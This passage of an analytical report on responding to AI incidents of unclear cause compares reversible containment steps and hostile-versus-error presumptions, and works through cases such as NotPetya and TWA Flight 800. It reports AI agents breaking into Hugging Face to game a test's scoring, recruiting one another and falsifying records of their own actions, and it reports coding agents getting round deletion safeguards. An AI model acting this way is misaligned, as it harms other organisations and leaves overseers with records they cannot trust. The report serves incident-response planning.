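| **Isolate suspect data centres** | Stops the fault spreading, but also stops healthy services | Cuts off the attacker, who learns that responders have noticed | Most useful before the agent has copied itself elsewhere |
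| **Plan for dangerous machines** | The ordinary off switch will probably work | The attacker may control the remote off switch | The machine may not obey a remote command |

Hardening is the most clearly useful of the three, but people can regret rushing it. Some of the bank failures in November 2026 came as banks hurried to install security patches. Careful hardening is worth doing whatever the cause, but it takes time that responders may not have.

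Isolation works against all three causes if responders pick the right data centre. Otherwise, they cut off healthy services while the faulty or hostile system keeps running. Isolation also depends on timing more than the other actions do, because an agent that has already spread may be running in places nobody has thought to isolate.

Planners preparing for dangerous machines can ignore the cause of an incident largely because they are only planning. The cause matters more when responders carry out the plan. Some players thought that shutdown switches would have to be built into machines, because a compromised system might not respond to a remote one. A plan written for the worst case would therefore also cover a malfunction, but it would require extra hardware. Smith and colleagues also report disagreement about whether civilians should destroy suspect machines, since they might wreck equipment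 that responders needed.

So the three options survive the test reasonably well, but none of them stops the agent that is already inside the payment network.

### Actions that only look neutral

Shutting a system down can erase whatever it held in temporary memory, and some other containment measures delete evidence more directly. For AI systems that remember past conversations, CoSAI's containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. CoSAI therefore tells responders to make forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before containment.

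Losing evidence is worse with AI than with most software, because investigators can't count on reproducing what the system did by running it again. The same malicious prompt may work in one session and fail in the next, so Meghnagi and colleagues expect investigators to rely mainly on logs.

CoSAI's order, which puts copying first, is hard to combine with Microsoft's one-hour target, at least for a large system. Copying first is harmless if the agent malfunctioned and has stopped doing damage. If the agent is still spreading, or a human attacker is still stealing data, each minute of copying allows more damage. A sensible compromise is often to cut the network connection and leave the machine running while specialists copy it, provided the agent can't do much harm on the isolated machine.

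Restoring from a backup has a similar problem. If last week's version of the agent had the same fault, restoring it brings the fault back. If somebody planted instructions in the agent's stored documents a month ago, last week's backup contains those instructions too. If the agent acted knowingly because of something it learned in training, an earlier version may have learned it as well.

Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise or corruption before using them, which should catch known malware and damaged files but is unlikely to catch a tendency in a model. CoSAI recommends rolling a model back to a "secure" version, but to pick one, responders need to know roughly when the trouble began, which requires some idea of the cause.

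Responders may want an AI model's help when there are many logs to read. CoSAI recommends using AI to gather data and summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target such tools. Responders can't rely on the suspect agent's own explanation, which may be mistaken or deliberately false, and another copy of the same model is a poor choice for the investigation.

Using somebody else's model is safer but has its own difficulties. Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked its logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM 5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data in-house. This also avoided the risk, which Hugging Face couldn't yet assess, of sending its logs to the company whose agents had broken in.

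The developer is the most useful source of help because it usually has the fastest access to the technical evidence. But *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident* argues that commercial and political pressure to settle quickly on a coherent story may also make it the least prepared to judge that evidence independently. This problem is more serious when the cause is a malfunction or adversarial action, because the developer's own product is under suspicion. If an outside customer misused the system, the developer can close the account and has little reason to protect the culprit. Whatever the cause, responders can use the developer's logs and technical advice while treating its conclusions as provisional.

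Wide shutdowns also cause harm. Players in RAND's four exercises expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects, but could not say how large these would be. In all four exercises, they doubted that the United States could shut down machines and control systems on a large scale, and they wanted ways to target the riskiest ones. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors.

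Responders who don't know the cause of an incident tend to order wider shutdowns. The AI Safety Institute describes organisations that can control an AI system but not observe it. They tend to take excessive countermeasures because they can't identify what went wrong. Responders who contain an incident before investigating it have the same problem unless they have good logs.

### Ranking actions by how easily they can be undone

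Defenders of the view can accept all of this and reply that responders should start with the steps that are easiest to reverse, so that a mistaken guess does little harm. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from four other countries gave similar advice about building AI systems in joint guidance on AI agents released on 1 May 2026. As quoted by the software company TinyFish, the guidance recommends "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

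| Action, from easiest to hardest to undo | How to undo it | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter inputs or slow the system down** | Lift the limit | Delayed work |
| **Revoke access to one tool or account** | Grant it again | Tasks interrupted halfway |
| **Disconnect the system but leave it running** | Reconnect it | Service in the meantime |
| **Copy the system, then shut it down** | Restart from the copy | Service, and anything the copy missed |
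| **Purge its memory or delete the model** | Rebuild or retrain, if possible | Evidence |
| **Destroy the machines** | Replace them | Evidence, and possibly other services |

RAND's players discussed counterattacks on the rogue agent ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area.

The first steps are only available if somebody has prepared them, and Meghnagi and colleagues also advise rehearsing them. They give the example of cutting an agent's access to one connector (its link to another service) within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. An operator that hasn't built this in may have to choose between leaving the agent alone and shutting everything down.

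The ranking has a weakness that is harder to prepare for, because whether a response can be reversed depends on the cause. If the payment network reopens and an ordinary fault returns, the operator can close it again, but that won't bring back copies a hostile agent has sent elsewhere in the meantime. Containment is usually easier to reverse than restoration, so the ranking favours staying closed when the operator is in doubt.

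But the effects of a closure become harder to reverse the longer it lasts. An hour without payments is mostly an inconvenience, whereas after a week some businesses may have failed. Evidence can also disappear if systems overwrite old logs on a schedule.

How long responders can put off the choice therefore depends on how long people can do without the system. OpenAI could leave the model from its September 2026 incident out of training indefinitely, because no hospital or bank was relying on it. In such cases responders can contain the incident first and take the weeks that a proper investigation may need. The payment network's operator can rely on the common first steps only until midday. It then has to decide, based on a guess about the cause, whether to reopen, perhaps with the agent locked out and staff doing its work by hand.

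Governments may have a few days before they must judge the cause. They can harden their own networks without accusing anyone, but if an agent is spreading abroad, they soon need help from countries they may also suspect.

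## The opposite presumptions of hostile action and of error

Responders may have taken every step that makes sense whatever the cause and still not know what happened. They then need a presumption, a default they treat as true until there is enough evidence against it, as a criminal court treats a defendant as innocent. Some people think responders should presume hostile action, meaning misuse or adversarial action by an AI system, until they can rule it out. Others think responders should presume error until somebody shows otherwise.

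Both camps confuse what responders should believe with what they should do, and separating the two resolves part of their dispute. The payment network's operator may believe that the maintenance agent probably misread a request and still keep the agent locked out in case it didn't.

### Hostile until cleared

People who presume hostile action would rather close a system needlessly than reopen it to an attacker, because a needless closure usually does less harm and they can recover from it.

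Attackers often have good reason to disguise an attack as a malfunction, as the makers of Stuxnet did, while a malfunction involves no motive to imitate an attack. Signs of an ordinary fault should therefore reassure responders less than they would like. AI agents have also begun to falsify records of their actions. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that at least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the software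 that scored their test rather than human investigators, but investigators work from the same records.

Responders who wait for proof of hostility may face a much larger incident by the time they have it. On the evening of 8 July 2026, a single agent posted the first message on an unauthorised message board. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident.

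Proof may also become slower to obtain. Greenblatt, who did most of the reading of the agents' records, wrote afterwards that the investigators' account of the agents' collective goals had shifted greatly during their last visit. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied on AI models, whose summaries were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at helping people understand them. He had no strong reason to fear that the models helping him would sabotage this inquiry, but he doesn't expect that to remain true. Greenblatt proposes no rule for responders, but if he is right, those who presume error until shown otherwise could end up presuming it for the whole crisis.

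Few people state the hostile presumption as a general rule. Harding's proposal to presume destructive intent comes close, but it applies only to incidents already known to be cyberattacks. For AI, the clearest statement comes from its critics. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) expect some readers to argue that a scheming AI could be catastrophic, so people should accept any kind of data as evidence of scheming and impose controls before it is too late. (Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing aims that people did not want.) They call this a "liberal decision criterion" but don't name anyone who holds it.

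Elsewhere, the presumption of hostile action is mostly implicit in what agencies do, as with the FBI's handling of a 1996 airliner explosion. In biodefence, by contrast, health officials ordinarily start by assuming that an outbreak is natural, because most are. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella, and officials at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, a criminal investigation found that members of a religious commune had contaminated the salad bars. The case is a good argument for considering deliberate release as a possible cause, but not for treating it as the leading explanation after every outbreak.

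### What is wrong with presuming hostility

Summerfield and colleagues argue against the liberal criterion. When people adjust their reading of the evidence to how bad the outcome would be, they invite groupthink and confirmation bias, and they damage the credibility of everyone in the field. The stakes should decide how cautiously people act, not how likely they think the danger is. The possible losses can therefore justify locking out the agent, but not telling ministers that it attacked.

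It is harder to know when responders have cleared a system. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find the root causes of the worst incidents, including which training produced the behaviour, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Few payment networks could stay shut that long. If responders treat every sign of a fault as a possible disguise, no evidence could end the presumption of hostile action. Someone has to decide beforehand what would end it, such as a check of records that the suspect system could not have accessed.

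Presuming hostility also leaves open what the hostile party wants. The Decoder's article, written soon after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that the agents had gone into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had spent most of their effort learning how the scoring software worked. Both accounts describe adversarial action, but a responder who had guarded only the answers would not have protected what the agents were mostly after.

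### Error until shown otherwise

Most computer failures are accidental, and a rare cause needs stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose that 95% of the next 1,000 AI incidents involve no attacker, the share In-Q-Tel found in its older collection. Suppose also that a suspicious clue, such as changes made at night through an unusual account, appears in 80% of attacks but also in 10% of malfunctions, because tired engineers sometimes do the same.

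| | Malfunctions | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | 950 | 50 |
| **Incidents with the clue** | 95 | 40 |

Of the 135 incidents with the clue, 40 are attacks, which is about 30%. The clue is eight times as common in attacks as in errors, and it raises the chance of an attack from 5% to about 30%, but error is still more likely. A second clue of the same quality would raise the chance to about 77% if it were independent of the first. Two clues from the same odd account are not independent, and investigators who treat them as separate evidence will be too sure.

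Adversarial action by an AI system was even rarer in the past. If it accounted for 5 incidents in 1,000, the same clue would raise its probability to about 4%.

The 95% figure is the weak point because it predates today's AI agents and averages over very different events. An outage in one's own network and an agent found inside a stranger's network shouldn't be counted together. Analysts have to choose which events to count first, and that choice can affect the result more than the clue does. Even 30% may be enough to justify a precaution that does little harm if it proves unnecessary, though the confidence each step needs is a separate calculation.

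The other argument for presuming error is that wrongly presuming hostility could lead to war. In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows because one side misreads what the other did, though neither wanted it to. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) describes how this can start. States break into one another's networks partly for defence, to learn what threats are coming. A state that discovers an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder is gathering information or preparing an attack, because the same access serves both purposes. If it assumes an attack is coming and responds with its own intrusions, the other state has the same reason to assume the worst.

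James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace applied the argument to nuclear weapons in a 2020 article on cyber warfare and inadvertent escalation. He identified three new ways in which a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake spying for an attack, malware could spread by accident from other military systems into nuclear ones, or a third party could carry out an operation that the state blamed on its opponent. Acton had human operators in mind. An AI agent that got into a military network while trying to raise its test score would fit his third case, except that the third party would not be a government and could not come forward to explain.

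Buchanan and Acton make a strong case against accusing or striking another state on a presumption, but not against containing a suspect agent on one's own servers. Some defensive steps fall in between. A government that raises the alert level of its forces because of a software fault may frighten a rival that sees the alert and doesn't know about the fault.

### Reading intent into what models do

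With AI, another reason to presume error is that humans easily see purpose where there is none. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that she could compose new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing Nim. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated request for an orange. A simpler explanation fitted the signing that wasn't cued. Nim had learned that making signs for food or tickles, in almost any order, eventually brought some.

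Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in much of the research on scheming. It relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, rarely defines in advance what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have beliefs and desires. One study reported that models often cheated when playing against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, when it might simply have played badly. Similarly, a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and only a pattern over many serves can show which.

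A responder can use this critique without accepting all of it. She can write down what a malfunction, or obedience to instructions, would have produced, and then look for anything in the incident that neither explains. She should also read the agent's instructions, because in several experiments the researchers told the model to reach its goal "at all costs" and then reported what it did.

The critique by Summerfield and colleagues concerns research claims, not emergency decisions, and is compatible with an operator locking out an agent on suspicion. They say that scheming is possible and that they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

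Shaffer Shane and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence. They accept that laboratory scenarios can be contrived and can't show how often scheming happens in ordinary use, so they searched records of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X. Among more than 183,420 of these records, from October 2025 to March 2026, they counted 698 incidents related to scheming. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but in some, coding agents got round safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and people lost important work.

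This answers the objection that the behaviour occurs only in staged experiments. It does less to answer the objection that the evidence is anecdotal, since the incidents are those that somebody found striking enough to post. The count also includes agents that went against instructions without hiding anything. Nobody knows how many conversations passed without incident, so the 698 can't be converted into a rate to replace the 5 in 1,000 in the arithmetic above.

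The Hugging Face intrusion is a better answer, because no experimenter wrote a story to tempt the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, because they thought it would help the group's work on cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. This doesn't fit the explanation that they were following instructions. The situation did put some pressure on them, since many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The finding that they "realised" rests heavily on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts, which Summerfield and colleagues warn may reflect only part of what drives a model. But the agents' messages to one another and several days of coordinated work also support it. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately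 acted against their users' intentions. In July 2025 a responder could reasonably treat adversarial action by an AI system as a hypothesis from the laboratory, but that is no longer reasonable.

### TWA Flight 800

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents, shares the investigation of transport disasters with the FBI, which looks for criminals and so starts from the opposite presumption. *General authority* (2017), a section of the U.S. Code, normally gives the NTSB's investigation priority over any other agency's. If the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI, though it may continue its own investigation.

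Congress added that handover rule on 1 November 2000, more than four years after TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996. The Boeing 747 was flying from New York to Paris, and all 230 people on board were killed. The FBI took charge, even though the law then gave the NTSB priority and the two agencies had an agreement dating from 1977.

At first the FBI had good reason to suspect that a crime had brought down TWA Flight 800. According to the CIA, which assisted the investigation, reports from dozens of eyewitnesses around Long Island made a missile seem plausible. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), the record of a May 1999 hearing, Senator Strom Thurmond noted that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995, and that a man was on trial for plotting to destroy American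 airliners. Most of the wreckage lay under 100 feet of water, so nobody could yet check it for signs of an attack.

Michael Marx, formerly the NTSB's chief metallurgist, told the hearing that by the autumn of 1996 investigators could see from the recovered wreckage how the aircraft had broken apart, and found no damage from a bomb or missile. He thought it was unreasonable to keep pushing those theories after that. According to The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800*, the FBI's own metallurgist, William Tobin, had told his superiors after about six weeks that the crash was an accident. The FBI kept its investigation open for 16 months and ended it in November 1997 without evidence of a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997).

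The investigation cost the FBI between $14 million and $20 million, The Spokesman-Review reported, a small sum if it settles whether 230 people were murdered. The effect on safety was more serious. In December 1996 the NTSB recommended design changes to reduce the chance of fuel tank explosions, and an internal FBI memo accused it of "going off on a tangent". In January 1997 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which had far more experience with explosions than the FBI, also concluded that the cause was mechanical. An ATF manager, Andrew Vita, testified that he was under orders not to pass the report to the NTSB. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case* reports that he read out a note he had made at the time, saying that the FBI was risking hundreds of lives because a hundred aircraft had the same wiring.

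The FBI called the accusation that it had hidden the ATF report "ludicrous" and produced an unsigned cover letter addressed to the NTSB. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no record that the letter or the report had arrived. According to its *Delivery of ATF Report on TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1999), the NTSB got an unofficial copy from the ATF but could not cite it in public, and so could not use it to press the aviation regulator for faster repairs. It is hard to say how much time this lost, because the NTSB's own recommendation had been public since December 1996. The FBI kept back an expert second opinion when the NTSB was almost alone in publicly defending the mechanical explanation.

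Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, thought the motive was to avoid helping a future suspect, since American prosecutors have to give defendants evidence that favours them and the report called the explosion an accident. This is one critic's inference, but an agency that presumes a crime does have a reason to treat evidence of an accident as a problem for its case, even though that evidence should end the presumption. The FBI also controlled photography in the hangar where investigators had laid out the wreckage, and Marx said he never received some of the pictures the FBI's photographer took for him.

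Public trust also suffered. Gallup's *Cause Of TWA Flight 800 Crash Not Settled In Americans' Minds* found that fewer than half of Americans accepted mechanical failure as the cause, though some people would probably have believed the popular theory about a stray US Navy missile no matter how the FBI behaved. In August 2000 the NTSB named an explosion in the centre wing fuel tank as the probable cause. It thought a short circuit outside the tank was the most likely trigger but could not establish this, according to Boston University's *What really happened to TWA Flight 800*.

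The handover rule followed ten weeks later, but Flight 800 may not have been the main reason for it. In *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), the Senate Commerce Committee complained that criminal investigations had delayed the NTSB's findings, citing two other air crashes and an accident at a railway crossing. Under the new rule, the FBI could have lawfully taken the lead in July 1996, since the rule requires only that a crime "may" have caused the accident. That test is sensible for the first weeks, but the rule does not say when the FBI must give priority back, and the trouble in this case came from the FBI keeping the lead.

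### The facts that should decide

Which presumption responders should adopt depends mainly on the step they are considering. They should presume hostile action when deciding on measures inside their own systems, such as locking out an agent or checking for copies, because a false alarm mostly wastes their time. Before taking measures against somebody else, they should presume error until they have evidence that would persuade an outsider.

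A long closure is harder to classify because it is an internal measure that hurts outsiders. In that case, responders should ask whether the harm is still growing. If the agent has stopped and they have cut it off from everything it could reach, they have time to presume error and look for the fault. If nobody can account for all its copies, they should keep treating it as hostile, even when a fault seems more likely.

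They should also look at how much an error would have to explain. In the payment network, the agent changed settings on servers it could already enter, and one misread request would explain all the changes. The Hugging Face agents spent days getting into another company's systems and recruited one another. A long series of separate mistakes could in principle produce the same record, but that is very unlikely.

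The last fact is whether evidence of an attack would have turned up by now if there had been one. The absence of bomb damage on Flight 800 became strong evidence against a bomb only after divers raised the wreckage. An agent's own records are poor evidence of innocence if the agent could have altered them, so the operator of a capable agent may have to wait for logs from machines the agent never touched. Responders who presume hostile action should list on the first day the evidence they would expect an attack to leave, and have it judged by someone who is not building the case against a suspect.

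These facts can support opposite presumptions within one incident. If an agent is spreading through networks in a rival country, responders have good reason to treat the agent as hostile and the rival government as innocent. They can then warn that government and ask for its help, which would be hard if they applied the same presumption to both.

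## NotPetya and other incidents whose cause was first misread

The presumption responders adopt would matter little if first judgments about an incident's cause were nearly always right. One way to test those judgments is to take incidents whose cause is now fairly well known and look at what people believed in the first hours or days. This works best where someone recorded the belief at the time, in a log, a bulletin or a notice to investors.

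NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, is the longest of the six cases below. It looked like ransomware, and analysts needed up to two days to see that it was built to destroy data. The British and American governments took nearly eight months to say who had released it, and one victim was still in court with its insurers almost six years after the attack. None of the six cases involved an AI agent acting on its own, though one, an outage at Cloudflare, began with a faulty input file for a machine learning model.

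### Entry through accounting software

On 27 June 2017, contacts in Ukraine told researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat research group, that a massive ransomware attack was under way and asked for help, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell back the key.

The malware had arrived through M.E.Doc, a tax accounting program that many companies doing business in Ukraine use. The attackers had stolen credentials for the program's update server, so customers received the malware from a supplier they trusted. *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes a backdoor that the attackers had added to one of the program's modules. ESET thought they could hardly have done this without access to the source code. The backdoor had been there for at least six weeks.

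Once inside a company, the malware spread from machine to machine on its own. At the American drugmaker Merck, it infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023). It eventually infected more than 40,000 machines there. In Ukraine alone, police counted more than 2,000 affected companies.

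Victims had good reason to think that criminals were after money. NotPetya encrypted their data, demanded $300 in bitcoin, and reused parts of Petya, a genuine ransomware program from 2016. It also used some of the same leaked hacking tools as WannaCry, which had spread across the world about six weeks earlier, encrypting files and asking for money. Matt Suiche was one of the first analysts to reject the ransomware reading, but the day before he did so, he had published a preliminary analysis that called the new malware an "enhanced WannaCry".

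### How analysts saw that nobody could recover the files

Ransomware has to be reversible, or victims will stop paying, so the criminals need a way to link each victim to the right key. In earlier programs of the Petya type, the ransom screen showed an installation ID, a long code containing the information needed to recover the key. The victim paid and sent the code, and the criminals used it to unlock the disk.

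The code in NotPetya's ransom note was random. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* explains that the attackers could extract no information from it, so they couldn't have decrypted a victim's disk even if they had wanted to. A few hours earlier, Suiche, of the security firm Comae, had also concluded in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware* that the malware was a wiper, meaning that it permanently destroys data. Unlike the 2016 Petya, it could not undo its changes to the part of the disk that starts the computer. Suiche thought the ransom demand was a lure for the media.

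A ransom note with no working decryption key is a kind of false flag, evidence planted so that responders blame the wrong party. In this case, the note made the attack look like the work of ordinary criminals.

Neither finding completely rules out incompetence, since a careless criminal could generate a useless code by mistake. But a mistake is unlikely given the care that went into the rest of the operation, including the weeks the attackers spent inside a supplier's update system. ESET concluded that the attackers had done everything they could to make decryption very unlikely.

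By the end of the second day, Virus Bulletin's *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain around the latest ransomware/wiper* (2017) relayed Kaspersky's finding and described victims as probably unable to decrypt their files, although much else was still unclear. The correction came this quickly partly because the malware was on thousands of machines, so any analyst could get a copy and take it apart without asking permission. Two teams did this and reached the same conclusion.

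### Who the target was

The list of victims suggested an attack on international business. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million and ports closed around the world. The malware also hit the food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries. Cyber Law Toolkit's *NotPetya (2017)* adds the delivery company FedEx and the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain. Reckitt Benckiser, which makes Dettol and Durex, had trouble with manufacturing and shipping for up to two months.

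NotPetya also had victims in Russia. Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia's article on the malware and is a weak source for details, lists infections there and in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Britain, the United States and Australia. The Russian infections seemed to give people who already suspected Moscow a reason to reconsider, because a government would not normally want to damage its own country's companies.

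How NotPetya entered networks was better evidence of its target than the list of victims. Attackers who wanted to disrupt world trade had little reason to begin with Ukrainian tax software. A foreign company could catch the malware because it filed taxes in Ukraine, and the infection could then spread through its internal network to offices that had never used the program. On 28 June ESET estimated that 80% of infections were in Ukraine and about 9% in Germany. The exact share is uncertain because ESET mostly sees its own customers' machines, but the concentration is too strong to be explained by where those customers are.

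On 30 June 2017, three days after the first infections, ESET described the outbreak in *TeleBots are back* as the latest in a series of attacks on Ukraine. It linked the outbreak to a group it called TeleBots, which had attacked Ukrainian financial institutions in 2016. ESET, a private company, had by then also published a view on the method of attack.

The British and American governments did not publicly blame Russia until 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. According to DW, a British minister said that his government "judges" that the Russian military was responsible. Washington followed within hours with the White House's four-sentence *Statement from the Press Secretary*, which called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine, but offered no evidence. Ukraine also blamed Russia, which rejected the accusation.

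Nobody has a precise figure for the damage. One estimate at the time of the accusation put companies' losses at more than $1.2 billion, while the White House put the damage in the billions. Merck alone later claimed $1.4 billion, so either the lower estimate was far too low or Merck claimed too much.

This sequence fits Rid and Buchanan's account of attribution as a process with several levels. Investigators understood the method within days and the motive soon after, but the official finding on who was responsible came long after most victims had rebuilt their computers.

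### What each reading told a victim to do

Everyone agreed that NotPetya was an attack, but they disagreed about what the attackers wanted. A victim who misjudged the attackers' aim would have responded in the wrong way.

| Reading | When it was available | What followed for a victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminals want money** | 27 June 2017 | Keep the encrypted disks, consider paying, report the crime to the police |
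| **Somebody wants to destroy data** | Within 48 hours | Do not pay, rebuild from backups, write off what has no backup |
| **Somebody is attacking Ukraine** | 30 June 2017 | Separate Ukrainian offices from the rest of the company, distrust Ukrainian software suppliers, expect another attack |
| **The Russian military did it** | 15 February 2018 | Little for engineers to do; lawyers check the insurance policy |

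Disconnecting healthy machines made sense whatever the attackers wanted, but Merck had little time to do it. In five minutes, before anybody could have judged what was happening, NotPetya reached roughly half of the machines it would ever reach there. Prompt isolation might have protected the rest.

Mistaking NotPetya for ransomware also did less financial harm than one might expect. If Merck had paid $300 for each of 40,000 machines, the total would have been about $12 million, less than 1% of the loss it later claimed. Most victims could not have paid and received a reply anyway, because the email address they were told to write to was soon blocked. Cyber Defense Magazine quotes Kaspersky's judgement that paying was "certainly pointless". Delay was the more serious danger, because a company that expected to buy back its files would have put off rebuilding.

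Companies in Ukraine most urgently needed to know how the intruder had got in. ESET's discovery meant that any company running M.E.Doc might have a backdoor on its computers, even if it had lost no files. Knowing whether the intruder was a criminal or a military officer would not have helped such a company. On 4 July, seven months before the British and American accusations, Ukrainian police seized the servers of the company that made M.E.Doc.

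### Merck and its insurers

In Merck's insurance claim, a great deal of money depended on the classification. Merck had "all-risk" property insurance, which covers loss from any cause the policy does not exclude. Its policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by "any government or sovereign power". When Merck reported its losses, the insurers reserved the right to deny coverage, and later denied it.

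The insurers had a reasonable argument about the facts. Simpson Thacher's *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023) reports that they relied on a consultant who had concluded that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack. If the attack had been the work of criminals seeking money, as first thought, the war exclusion could not have applied.

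A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck in January 2022, and the state's appellate court agreed on 1 May 2023. Eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000, about half of Merck's total claim, according to Sams (2023) in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*.

The insurers lost even though nobody disproved their claim that Russia was responsible. The judges held that the exclusion requires military action, regardless of whether a government or a private group is responsible (Carrier Management, 2023). They wrote that applying it would stretch the word "hostile" to "its outer limit", because the attackers had struck a civilian company that sold accounting software to other civilian companies. The judges considered the attack wholly outside any armed conflict. The White House had taken nearly the opposite view five years earlier, when it cited NotPetya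 as evidence of Russia's part in the continuing conflict in Ukraine.

A court reading an insurance exclusion narrowly and a government accusing a rival can both be right, since they are answering different questions. There may therefore be no single account of the cause that every institution will accept. Responders who say publicly that an incident was or was not an act of war may later be quoted by parties they did not expect.

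A victim whose policy excludes acts of war has a financial interest in blaming criminals, while its insurer has one in blaming a state. Insurers were proposing changes to their war exclusions before the appellate ruling, and K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers Proposed* (2023) describes how attention turned to those proposals afterward. If the new wording makes payment depend on whether a state was involved, insurers and policyholders will again argue over attribution, which the New Jersey judges could avoid deciding. Harm caused by an AI agent that nobody directed would be even harder to classify, because the old wording excludes acts of governments and no government would be involved.

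### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare delivers and protects traffic for a large number of websites. At 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025 its network began to fail, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages. Staff suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. The company's chief executive published a candid account the same day (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

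The cause was a database change that engineers had made at 11:05, which made a query return duplicate entries. The query supplied a file listing the traits used by Cloudflare's bot detection system, a machine learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

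By the definition used here, this was an AI malfunction, though a very ordinary one, caused by the system's configuration rather than the model.

Three things pointed to an attack. The most puzzling was that the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the new file it produced every five minutes was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. Prince writes that this was very unusual for an internal error. Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's status page went down too. It ran on another company's systems, so some of the team thought an attacker must be targeting both. Finally, a network of hijacked machines called Aisuru had launched a series of very large DDoS attacks, and staff wondered in their chat room whether this was the next one.

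Meanwhile the team tried to fix the service that had shown the first symptoms by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. By 13:37 it was confident that the file was the cause. It stopped the faulty file from spreading, replaced it with an older one, and had most traffic flowing by 14:30. Everything was working by 17:06.

The misreading therefore lasted at most about two hours. Prince does not say how much it delayed the team, and some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the crash was several steps away from the database change. One of his remedies is to check the company's own configuration files as strictly as files from strangers. This would help whether a mistake or an intruder produced the next bad file, so nobody would need to know which.

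### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a water pump failed at the Curran-Gardner water district in Illinois. A consultant investigating the failure saw a login from a Russian address in the control system's records. The district told the federal environmental agency as a precaution, according to CIO's *FAQ*.

On 10 November a state intelligence centre circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone in Russia had broken into the district's system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. The report leaked, a blogger spread the story, and for a few days the United States seemed to have suffered a foreign attack on its water supply.

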